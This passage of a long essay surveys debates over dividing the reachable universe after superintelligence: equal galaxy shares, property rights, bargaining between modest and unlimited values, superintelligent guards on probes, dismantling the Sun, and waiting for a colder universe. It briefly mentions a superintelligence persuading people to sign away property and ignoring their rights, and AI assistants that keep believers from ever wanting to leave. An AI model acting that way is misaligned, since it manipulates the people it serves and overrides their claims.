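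Leaving most of it open might also improve behaviour before superintelligence arrives. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when it arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that would delay it. The supplement also raises the worry that people would spend the period before then competing for advantage. Later rounds wouldn't remove the incentive completely, since people could use an early lead to win them.

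### Copies and dogmatic owners

If later rounds each give equal shares to everyone then alive, people can gain by copying themselves, a problem that a single allotment avoids. Someone with a million copies would raise her share from one part in 8 billion to about one part in 8,000. The critic suggests counting all of a person's copies as one claimant, and treating forcing other kinds of offspring to be loyal as a violation of their rights.

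Splitting one person's share between two copies might work in the first year. After a few centuries apart, though, the copies could have different memories, friends and politics, and giving them half a share each would treat them worse than two strangers. Giving copies full shares once they have diverged enough would encourage people to make copies early. A one-time allotment to people alive in 2040 would avoid this, but everyone born later would depend on gifts.

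Other readers worry about what owners would do with their shares. One objects that large regions would go to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. A defender replies that the bans on slavery and torture would apply there too, perhaps along with a right to leave, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than wars of religion. The defender also doubts that a community would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

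The historical evidence for that last claim comes from communities that had no reliable way to stop their members from changing their minds. Another reader points out that believers could tell an AI system to keep them faithful, and that the practice could spread as people competed to show their devotion. A right to leave wouldn't help someone whose AI assistant kept her from ever wanting to leave. The defender suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who lack some understanding of what they are giving up, but agreeing on how much understanding is enough could be as hard as defining torture.

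### Whether anyone could own a galaxy

Simon Lermen rejects the whole discussion in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026). Lermen argues that property rights depend on someone with the power to enforce them, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any state. The Aztecs were rich, but their wealth didn't protect them from Spaniards with better weapons. Even an AI system that formally respected property could persuade people to sign theirs away. And a system that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

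In a comment on the essay, Alexander argues that property could survive if companies succeed in training AI systems to follow a published specification, as they try to do now. The specification would tell the systems to obey the law, and the transition might happen too fast for anyone to replace the existing economy. Lermen replies that rules written for chatbots are unlikely to govern a superintelligence. Another commenter puts more than 90% probability on outcomes in which a superintelligence ignores property rights, but thinks a group that controlled one might still use something like property rights to divide space among themselves.

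In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the philosopher and writer Guive Assadi sees a motive for AI systems to respect human property, since they might fear that if they rob humans, they could be robbed next. This gives AI systems a reason for restraint only if they expect to become vulnerable themselves, so a system that expected to stay the most powerful would have much less to fear.

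Lermen's argument is a stronger objection to the hope that shares in AI companies will entitle their holders to galaxies than it is to the AI 2040 scheme. That scheme assumes that people have already made superintelligence trustworthy, and it creates new claims by agreement instead of relying on old ones. The point about arbitrary wealth even supports giving everyone an equal claim. But if people can buy claims with assets on Earth, trading will reproduce the old distribution of wealth, and an AI system that cared about people might have no more reason to preserve it than before.

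Even with trustworthy AI, enforcement would be difficult over such distances. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and would then have little reason to go to war. The paper develops an idea mentioned in the supplement, putting a superintelligent guard on every spacecraft. The guard would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, torturing minds on a vast scale or building weapons that could destroy the universe. No further probe could leave without a copy of the guard.

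Owning a galaxy under this scheme would be more like holding a licence than owning a house, since owners would have to accept surveillance of every large industrial facility. A fault shared by all the guards could also endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless someone could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules. A commenter on Lermen's essay thinks such limited ownership would still be the better bargain, because other people care whether a galaxy contains torture and would demand a great deal in exchange for the right to exclude inspectors.

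### Equal shares, first possession, desert and free exchange

The dispute draws on four familiar norms for deciding who gets what. Each works well on Earth partly because laws and customs settle details that the norm leaves open.

Equal shares suit a known group of people dividing something they can measure. They also have an advantage when nobody knows how value grows with resources, provided that everyone's benefit follows the same curve. If that curve is logarithmic or saturating, moving a galaxy from someone with many to someone with few raises the total benefit, so an equal division is best. If it is linear, every division gives the same total. Equal shares therefore do at least as well as any other division on all of these curves, which is about as definite as guidance gets at this scale.

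But the norm doesn't determine who counts. If a trillion digital minds had claims alongside 8 billion people, the people's combined share would fall below 1%. The norm also doesn't determine what to equalise, since a galaxy that only the fastest probes could reach is worthless to someone whose probes travel at half the speed of light. One solution to the second problem is an auction in which everyone gets the same number of tokens, which can only be used to bid for galaxies. Nobody would then have reason to envy another person's galaxies, because they could have bid for them with their own tokens, but someone would still have to decide who gets tokens.

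**First possession** gives a wild fish to whoever catches it, and many countries once gave land to whoever farmed it. Applying this norm to galaxies requires defining possession. If launching a probe is enough, Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest design would let whoever controlled the Sun's output for six hours claim every galaxy reachable at 80% of light speed. If the probe has to arrive first, owners would have a reason to burn energy on faster probes, and Forethought warns that such a race could waste much of the resources at stake.

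People usually defend first possession on the ground that it rewards useful effort and leaves enough for others, but claiming everything in an afternoon does neither. The danger begins within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources there and make its advantage permanent. A rule for dividing galaxies would have to be in force before that happened.

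The altruists' tenth is based on desert, the idea that people who do good deserve a reward. Pay and prizes on Earth have customary sizes, but there is no custom for how many galaxies a good deed is worth. The reward would therefore depend far more on where the judges set the threshold than on what anyone had done. The tenth comes to 2 billion galaxies, assuming expansion at light speed. If a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies, nearly 900 times an ordinary share. If 800 million qualified, each would get 2.5, roughly doubling their share.

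*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* adds that any such scheme would be easy to game. Judges could avoid this by considering only what people did before the scheme was announced, but then it couldn't encourage anyone to behave better. Alexander suggests honour as a reward instead. He argues that future historians will study the people alive now very closely, and may honour those who helped as Christians honour St Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. Such honour would take up very few galaxies, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that good people deserve longer lives.

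Free exchange lets people correct a poor first division by swapping galaxies they don't want for things they do. It works best when both sides understand what they are giving up and can enforce the deal, which are both harder when trading galaxies. In an example from Forethought, someone on Earth keeps his side of a bargain for 2 million years before he learns that his partner in the Andromeda galaxy has been cheating. Trade between people with different values could still bring large gains, but over such distances it would need something like the guards to enforce it.

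The norms also conflict. If everyone starts with 2.5 galaxies and nine people in ten sell theirs to the tenth, each buyer has 25 galaxies and everyone else has none. Someone who believes in free exchange would accept this if the sales were voluntary and informed. Someone who believes in equal shares would accept it if she cares only about the starting point, but would object strongly if she cares about what people end up with. Asking who deserves the galaxies doesn't settle the matter, because the buyers may have done nothing to earn them beyond being rich in 2040. Another commenter on the critic's essay notes that the usual defences of inequality, that it rewards hard work and keeps markets functioning, would no longer apply once AI does the work.

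Societies on Earth keep revisiting such conflicts. They let people trade, tax the results, change the rules on inheritance, and argue again at the next election. They can do this because the property stays within their reach. Once probes have left for galaxies that will soon be out of contact, the only way to tax those galaxies or change the terms is through whatever guards the probes carry. Staged release keeps some of the property within reach of later decisions, so the order and timing of the stages matter as much as the size of anyone's first share.

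## Splitting the universe between modest and unlimited values

Some of the people who received galaxies under the AI 2040 scheme would have little use for them, while others would want as many as they could get. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay from 2025, proposes dividing the reachable universe between these two kinds of values. Earth and its surroundings would be used to satisfy values that need only a human-sized amount of resources, and the distant galaxies would be used for values that can always be served by more. The author thinks both kinds could be about 99% satisfied, but gives such an outcome only about a 5% chance.

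### Ten levels and four premises

The modest values, which the author calls mundane, include raising children, being admired by friends and partying at the weekend. They soon gain little from extra resources, concern the near future more than the distant one, and are tied to physical things and places. The unlimited values, which the author calls exotic, include maximising total well-being. They keep gaining in proportion to resources, weigh all times equally and count a simulated life the same as a physical one. Most people hold both kinds, so the proposal is partly a compromise between each person's own values.

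The evidence that modest values saturate is weak. The author imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger, and reports that the part that enjoys weekend parties doesn't care. But as with the bird survey, failing to respond to a larger number doesn't show that the extra amount is worthless. The author concedes that people making real decisions about distant galaxies might behave differently.

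In the author's sketch, ten concentric levels surround Earth. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Levels further out have people who live for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies, then people in virtual worlds. The outermost levels contain whatever best satisfies idealised values, possibly without any conscious beings. One reader objects that this arrangement gives up more than 90% of the universe's value. The author prefers dividing space to dividing time, because if time were divided, people on Earth would eventually be told that their million years were over.

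The forecast rests on four premises.

| Premise | Author's odds | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% | Humanity dies out first |
| Both kinds of value have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% | One kind dominates, or misaligned AI systems compete for the stars |
| The two kinds still want different resources | 45% | Modest values come to want distant galaxies |
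| The division lasts | 30% | Nobody can enforce it, or attack proves easier than defence |

Multiplying the odds gives 5%, which is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold. If the figures are four separate estimates, the chance that all four premises hold could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how they are correlated. For example, an early agreement enforced by reliable AI systems would make both of the last two premises more likely. In reply to a reader, the author gave a range of 5–10%.

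The author defends the first premise by arguing that several different processes lead to the same division. In a market, those with modest values would trade distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth. A single ruler who held both kinds of value would use each resource for whichever value it served best. Even in a war, each side would fight hardest for what it wanted most. A reader doubts this last claim and expects a war to end with one side taking everything. That seems more likely if the unlimited side wins, because its values are linear and Earth's matter is as useful to it as any other matter.

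The distant galaxies might also go to settlers who want only to spread. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that such settlers would have almost no advantage over settlers who want to fill space with happy people. The second group can put the same effort into expanding and start creating happy lives only after the frontier has moved on. Their probes would need some extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. In an endless universe even that gap would eventually decide the race, but the reachable universe is too small for it to matter. The argument depends on the second group being patient enough to put off their real aim for billions of years, and able to keep the galaxies they reach.

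### Preserving Earth and remaking the rest

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, reach a similar division of the universe from a different starting point. They imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows but can't do its own moral reasoning. If people told it to maximise welfare, it might replace them with something that produces welfare more efficiently. Many people think that improving the world is good but that replacing everyone in it would be terrible. As a compromise, Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and rearranging everything else to produce as much moral value as possible.

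In a version of this proposal from 2014, Bostrom would keep the Milky Way for people and turn almost everything else into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The galaxy is such a small part of the whole that the pleasure-maximising side would lose almost nothing.

The case for Earth in *Stratified Utopia* depends on people wanting little, and it weakens if they start to want more. Baum and Owe instead argue from the worth of what already exists on Earth, which doesn't depend on how much people want. Their argument extends to other inhabited planets, which they suggest preserving too, leaving unaltered patches in an otherwise remade universe.

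Preserving Earth would also be a hedge against an AI system misunderstanding its instructions. If the system filled space with smiley faces instead of happiness, life on Earth would still have value, provided the boundary held. Baum and Owe also hope that a compromise could prevent a war over what to do with the universe.

Baum and Owe consider two objections. Someone who wants to maximise value will want to remake Earth too, and they admit they can't definitively refute this. Someone who values natural processes may want to leave the whole cosmos alone. They reply that almost nobody would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into Earths must be an improvement. This reply is persuasive for a dead planet that would become another Earth, but less so for one that would become hedonium, which many people wouldn't recognise as an improvement.

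### What a bargain would give each side

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that both sides believe make the world better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group holds the total view, which ranks populations by their total welfare. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes every other galaxy, both get nearly the best future they can imagine. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues more generally that a compromise should give each side more than it could expect from a winner-takes-all fight, unless their values are complete opposites.

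To work out how much each side would get, let x be the fraction of the reachable universe that goes to the modest side. Suppose that side values its share at x/(x + s), which climbs towards a ceiling of 1 and is halfway there when x equals s. The unlimited side values its own share at 1 − x. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would have if they failed to agree. If both would then have nothing, the product is

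N(x) = (1 − x) · x/(x + s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2sx − s = 0, so x = √(s² + s) − s, which is close to √s when s is small. If s is one millionth, the modest side gets about 0.1% of the reachable universe.

Suppose instead that the modest side's value is 1 − e^(−x/s), the earlier saturating curve with a ceiling of 1. The product is then greatest where e^(x/s) = 1 + (1 − x)/s, which makes x close to s ln(1/s). For the same s, the modest side gets about 0.0014%, about 70 times less than before. The table converts the shares using 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars, and adds a case in which s is a single star.

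| Where the curve bends (s) | Modest side's share if its value is x/(x + s) | Its share if its value is 1 − e^(−x/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth, or 20,000 galaxies | 0.1%, or 20 million galaxies | 0.0014%, or about 276,000 galaxies |
| One star | About 100 billion stars | About 51 stars |

If s is one star, which is closer to what "human scale" suggests, the modest side gets roughly a galaxy like the Milky Way under one curve and a small neighbourhood around the Sun under the other.

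This is because Nash's rule keeps giving to the modest side until a little more would raise its gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other side's. The modest side's last unmet wants shrink slowly on the first curve, so the rule keeps giving it more, but they vanish almost at once on the exponential curve. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the related point in *Liberalism Forever* that even great abundance wouldn't end trade, because people whose wants approach a limit without reaching it still have reasons to prefer one thing to another.

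As with the earlier curves, we cannot distinguish these two using any evidence about people. Even if s is a single star, they differ by only about two parts in 10¹⁴ at humanity's present power use.

The case for making some bargain is much stronger than the case for any particular border. In every cell of the table, both sides get at least 99.9% of the most they could have. If they instead fought a war that each had an even chance of winning outright, each could expect about half. Someone who holds either kind of value therefore has a clear reason to prefer the split to the war, whichever curve is right. Nash's rule also doesn't require comparing a happy family on Earth with a galaxy of hedonium, because doubling the units in which one side measures its value doesn't change the split.

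The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If each side would keep half of everything, the modest side would refuse any smaller share, because on both curves a larger share always has more value. But on the first curve, with s at one millionth, the modest side would lose only about a tenth of a percent of its total value by going from half of everything to 0.1%. A small favour closer to home could make up for that loss.

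*Stratified Utopia* treats near and far resources separately, so each side can do the other a favour by giving up the kind it values less. In its example, each side values all of its preferred kind at 100 and all of the other kind at 1. Each starts with half of both, for a total value of 50.5. If the modest side takes all the near resources and the unlimited side takes all the far ones, each side's total rises to 100.

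Two sides with unlimited values have less to offer each other. If both want as many galaxies as possible and don't care where they are, one side's gain is the other's loss. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that similar values can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Goldstein and Salib object that this treats the amount to be divided as fixed. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in computing, they could work together to get to galaxies that would otherwise recede out of reach. Both would benefit, but they would still disagree about what to do with the extra galaxies.

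The timing of a bargain also matters. *Convergence and Compromise* considers people who value outcomes at f(x) + y, where f levels off as their private comforts x increase, while y, the amount they spend on ideals, counts linearly. Early on, such people might give up claims to distant galaxies in exchange for comfort. Once they have every comfort, they have only y left to bargain over, and they behave like people with unlimited values.

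Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives another reason to bargain early. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If both value resources logarithmically, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so agreeing to take 5,000 each is far better for both. If they value resources linearly, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to each, so the deal gains them nothing. To limit the harm from uninformed deals, the paper considers capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%.

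### Wants that don't stop at Earth

Status is the most obvious human want without a limit. People who are happy with what they own may become unhappy when their neighbours acquire more. But *Stratified Utopia* argues that people show off with expensive things rather than large ones. Land near Earth would be scarce and expensive, while distant galaxies would be cheap. Rivals could also agree not to waste resources on a race that leaves their ranking unchanged.

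*Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that this would contain the problem. People might want more galaxy-sized artworks than their rivals, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Some might consider twice as many blissful copies of themselves twice as good. Great wealth hasn't so far turned most self-interested desires into altruistic ones. By the paper's estimate, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

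If such wants are common, the distant galaxies may not go to anyone trying to do good. Forethought guesses that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear wants will be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up only 1% of that group. Modest values might also become unlimited if people thought about them for long enough, a possibility discussed in a later section.

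Values that concern what happens everywhere pose a different difficulty. Someone who cannot accept torture anywhere won't be content with a peaceful Earth. The bargaining calculation left such people out because it assumed the modest side doesn't mind what the other side does with its share.

Suppose instead that the modest side's value is x/(x + s) − c(1 − x), where c measures how much it objects to the other side's plans. When c is 1, it objects to a universe full of those plans as strongly as it wants its own region. If the talks fail, the distant galaxies stay empty and both sides again get nothing. With s at one millionth, the modest side's share under Nash's rule rises from 0.1% when c is 0 to about half when c is 1 and about three quarters when c is 2. The same holds for the exponential curve. Once the objection is this strong, the border depends mostly on c, which gives people a reason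 to exaggerate their objections.

Narrower agreements might do better. If people object to torture but not to hedonium, banning torture everywhere could satisfy them while the other side gives up little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes similar trades, in which people with different private aims agree to spend more on things that many of them value. This works only if they share some aims.

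Some conflicts have no such solution. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagines one person who thinks wild nature is full of suffering and another who thinks life managed entirely by AI is a kind of torture. The author replies that people with strong views about suffering usually care about its total amount, and so care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But no number of distant galaxies would resolve the author's own example, in which some believers would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

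People who object to what others do can also be extorted. Someone who doesn't mind cruelty could threaten to create a lot of it unless others give in. *Convergence and Compromise* calculates that if bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, using 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats would make the future worse than nothing. A bargain that seemed to satisfy everyone could still turn out terribly if it left such threats possible.

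Even without threats, the split may seem unfair. *Stratified Utopia* admits that "Grabbing almost all the stars isn't nice" but argues that fairness should depend on how much each side values its share, not on how many stars it contains. By that measure, with the first curve and s at one millionth, both sides are 99.9% satisfied.

The modest side could fairly reply that the rule penalises it for being easy to please. It could get more by exaggerating its wants. On the first curve, claiming an s 100 times as large would get it ten times the territory. If everyone had equal claims and could trade them, as in the AI 2040 scheme, modest people would at least get something in return for the galaxies they gave up.

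### Keeping a bargain across galaxies

A simple division of territory requires less monitoring than most contracts. People who care only about Earth don't need to know what is happening in a distant galaxy, as long as nobody returns to take their territory. Cosmic expansion will eventually make such a return impossible except from within the Milky Way's own group of galaxies, where people with modest values would need lasting protection from any neighbours.

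Bargains about what each side does with its territory are much harder to check. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to run some hedonium if Andy, in Andromeda, runs copies of Earl. From outside, a computer running hedonium would probably look much like one running Earl. Even if Earl could tell the difference, his news would be 2 million years old, and warning Andy's other trading partners might take even longer. Forethought notes that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. The delay from Andromeda is about eight million times as long.

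The superintelligent guard that Forethought would put on every probe could solve this by checking locally. Earl and Andy could ask the guards at both ends to enforce their contract, and neither would have to wait for news of the other. The guards might also collect taxes for shared projects such as research or defence against aliens.

Forethought wants the expected number of guard failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be well below one. With a guard in each of 10²² star systems, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be far smaller than one in 10²². Using many designs would reduce the danger of a shared fault but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed.

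Choosing the guards' rules is just as difficult. Broad rules that are hard to change could stop moral progress everywhere, while colonists may find ways around rules that are narrow or easy to change. Forethought suggests letting legitimate authorities update the rules, for instance after a vote, but updates will eventually be unable to reach the most distant settlements. It recommends reflecting carefully before setting the rules, even if this delays the first probes.

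The guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted out of contact. By then a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, and most future lives might be free of surveillance. But nothing would stop a colony from torturing its inhabitants, so people who agreed only on condition of a universal ban would no longer have one.

Guards would also be hard to reconcile with the firewalls proposed in *Stratified Utopia*. These would prevent people in the inner levels from learning about the outer ones, because ordinary concerns might seem trivial beside what is happening there. People behind a firewall couldn't check whether the other side was keeping its promises. They would have to rely entirely on guards their ancestors had chosen, and might not know there was a bargain to enforce.

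## Spending a star's energy now, later or never

Even after agreeing on who gets each star, the owners still have to decide when to use it. The Sun will shine for billions of years, and almost all of its light misses the planets. A civilisation with the right machinery could take the Sun apart to stop the waste, leave it alone because people are attached to it, or store its energy until the universe is colder and each joule might do more.

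### Taking the Sun apart

*On Eating the Sun*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass into computers, fuel and other machinery within 10,000 years. The Sun holds most of the matter within four light years, and the essay argues that building computers takes much more energy than running them if mass is counted as energy. Groups competing for power would each want the material before their rivals got it. A single coordinated authority would have less reason to hurry, but the essay predicts that it would dismantle the Sun too, since it could turn the machines into something else later.

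Several readers doubted the timetable. One estimated that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as it emits in about 20 million years, half of which the Sun already holds as heat. Supplying the other half within 10,000 years would require about a thousand times the Sun's present power, and the machinery would have to get rid of the waste heat. The total energy is less of a problem, because it is only about a millionth of the energy in the Sun's mass.

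Another reader argues that even an environmentalist should want to dismantle the Sun quickly, because people could reverse that but could never recover the light it has already given off. Someone else replies that environmentalism means letting natural things carry on as they are. A civilisation that could turn any kind of matter into energy would also have little to lose by waiting. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over 10 billion years. A civilisation that relied on fusion would lose more, because the Sun is using up the same fuel.

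The strongest objections are moral. One reader expects most people to want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and thinks that if humanity ever dismantles the Sun, it will probably be because a fanatical dictatorship has taken power. Defenders of the idea point out that lighting the Earth takes less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an artificial source could look the same from the ground. This wouldn't satisfy people who want the actual Sun to survive. A compromise proposed in the comments would remove two thirds of the Sun's mass and use mirrors to keep the Earth bright. The remaining star would be a red dwarf, a small, dim star that could last for trillions of years.

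Keeping the Sun would be easy to justify if the only loss were its material, because the reachable universe has something like 10²² other stars and very few people have feelings about any of them. The argument for dismantling it is that the Sun is the nearest large supply of material, so leaving it alone might delay the first probes to other galaxies.

### Whether losing 200 galaxies matters

One defender of dismantling estimated that a two-year delay would put 0.00000004% of the reachable universe, or 200 galaxies containing 80 trillion stars, permanently out of reach, and called the loss horrifying. Another reader asked, "Why is this horrifying? Are we doing anything with those galaxies right now?" Even without a delay, nobody would reach them for billions of years.

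A third reader compared preventing the loss to adopting a health policy that would improve the world's health by the same percentage. The policy would save about three lives, the reader said, but nobody would set up a world dictatorship to impose it. The defender replied that governments often make compromises that lead to more than three deaths, whereas 80 trillion stars would be worth more than anything people have ever had.

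The figure of 200 galaxies is probably too high. Ord calculates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so a two-year delay would lose about six. The percentage is roughly right, since six of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies is 0.00000003%. The defender must have assumed about 500 billion reachable galaxies, 25 times Ord's count, to get 200 from that percentage.

Keeping the Sun might not cause any delay. Another reader pointed out that the probes Armstrong and Sandberg describe take little energy to launch. Even with 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take only about a thousandth of the energy needed to dismantle the Sun. The defender accepted that dismantling the Sun was therefore largely irrelevant to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

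That settles the practical dispute, but other delays could still lose galaxies, and the readers never agreed on whether to judge such a loss by its size or by its share of the whole. These two views correspond closely to linear and logarithmic value. Suppose the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ lives and a delay loses a fraction f of them. On the linear curve, the loss is f × 10⁵⁸, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸ lives for the two-year delay. On the logarithmic curve, the loss is very nearly k × f, however large the universe is. If k is one trillion, the two-year delay is about as bad as losing 400 lives today. On the saturating curve, the loss is practically zero.

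People who judge by fractions therefore treat value as logarithmic, while people who count stars treat it as linear. Even if everyone agreed to use fractions, they wouldn't get a usable answer, because the logarithmic loss depends on k, the point where the curve bends, which we can't infer from past choices. If k is 10²⁰ instead of a trillion, the same delay is as bad as losing 40 billion lives.

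A market might avoid the need to know what a galaxy is worth compared with a real Sun. One reader suggests giving everyone alive an equal share of the universe, much as in the AI 2040 scheme, and letting those who want to keep the Sun use their own shares to replace the galaxies lost through delay. The reader estimates that 160 people could cover each year of delay by giving up a tenth of their wealth. On Ord's figures, a dozen people giving up the same fraction could replace the three lost galaxies.

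### How much delay to accept for safety

Delay also prevents the lives that people would have lived in the meantime. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the local supercluster could support 10³⁸ digital lives per century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If everyone is biological, with 10 billion people around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

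Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Haste could cause such a catastrophe, and he calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, notes that in arguments about the long-term future, the phrase usually means the loss from never expanding, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

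The calculation is simple. If p is the probability that humanity survives to settle the galaxies, L is the number of years for which they remain usable, and D is the delay, the expected number of lives is proportional to

p × (L − D)

Suppose that waiting raises p from 99% to 100%. Waiting and acting now are then equally good when D is 1% of L, which is 10 million years if L is a billion years. The number of lives lost per second cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether it is 10²⁹ or 10¹³. Counting lost galaxies instead of lost time gives a similar answer, since at three galaxies a year it would take about 67 million years to lose 1% of the 20 billion within reach.

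The conclusion also holds on the other two value curves, where a delay loses less value. With k at one trillion and 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, the same percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of about 650 million years on the logarithmic curve and nearly the whole billion years on the saturating one. Realistically, people can only affect delays of years or decades. Even on the linear curve, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. People who disagree about the value of the lost galaxies can therefore agree to put safety first, provided that the delay makes the world safer.

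The argument does require giving weight to people who will never exist if things go wrong. Someone who cares only about people alive now has much more reason to hurry, because about 170,000 of them die each day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long those people should want to wait before superintelligence is launched. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If the choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

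If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in his model is usually less than ten years. The difference between ten million years and less than ten comes mainly from whether future people count, an old dispute in population ethics that learning the number of stars does little to settle.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues consider a much longer delay. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Erasing a bit forces a memory cell that could be in either of two states into one of them, and the disorder the cell loses has to pass to its surroundings as heat.

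The coldest widely available place to put waste heat is empty space, which radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, this temperature falls exponentially towards a minimum of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. The table shows how many bits a computer running at Landauer's limit could erase with the Sun's present output.

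| When | Temperature of space | Least energy per bit | Bits erased with one second of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules | 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ |
| In 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² joules | 4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| In 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ |

A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards to clear them. It would still have to erase bits when it corrected errors or needed fresh memory. If those erasures are the limit on computation, waiting until the universe reaches its final temperature multiplies the total amount of computation by about 10³⁰. The Earth's mass, turned into energy at that temperature, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

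Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this might explain why astronomers see no signs of aliens. Advanced civilisations may have claimed their territory long ago and gone to sleep until the universe cools. The paper calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of animals that sleep through hot summers. The sleepers would have a reason to wake up once the temperature stops falling, because waiting longer would bring no further benefit.

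In practice the gain would be smaller. A computer's own heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings, and one running close to the final temperature would need about 100 quadrillion years to cool down after each erasure. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. The paper treats a machine at that temperature as more realistic. Such a machine would gain a factor of about 300 million over one running today.

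### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation could start computing now without giving up any of the later gain. Erasing bits uses up negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. It takes one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space.

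For example, a civilisation could run an engine between a hot object and a cold one and use the work to erase bits, sending the disorder into the cold object. It could continue until the two objects reached the same temperature. If S is their total entropy at the start and S_max their total entropy at the end, the number of bits erased is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

This formula doesn't include the temperature of space. The original argument assumes that a civilisation's energy store can supply work but can't absorb disorder, so that all the disorder has to go into space. But the universe is full of stars, planets and gas at different temperatures, which could absorb much of it.

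Waiting would become worthwhile only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature. Its last source of work would then be the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling sky. Using this difference a little at a time would achieve almost nothing, because halving each temperature step doubles the number of steps but cuts the work from each to a quarter. The civilisation would get far more work by waiting and running its engine once, at the end. Even then, waiting might be unnecessary for a long time, because the civilisation could trap some of the background radiation in a container and use that as another cold object.

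Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument about the thermodynamics, though they acknowledge that a more realistic model of the thinning background radiation might undermine both sides. On their account, a civilisation loses the later gain by letting heat escape uncontrolled into space, and the Sun constantly releases heat this way. If they are right, the falling temperature is a reason to take control of stars early, though not to sleep afterwards. That gives some support to people who want to dismantle the Sun soon.

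### How patient a civilisation would have to be

Suppose that waiting would multiply the value of a star's energy by 10³⁰. Someone who discounts the future at an annual rate r values a benefit T years away at 1/(1 + r)ᵀ of what it would be worth today, so waiting is worthwhile only if 10³⁰ is greater than (1 + r)ᵀ. The natural logarithm of 10³⁰ is about 69, so for small rates, r must be below about 69/T. For a wait of a trillion years, the limit is about 7 in 100 billion per year.

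| Yearly discount rate | Wait that cancels a 10³⁰-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2,300 years |
| 0.1% | 69,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 69 million years |
| 7 in 100 billion | 1 trillion years |

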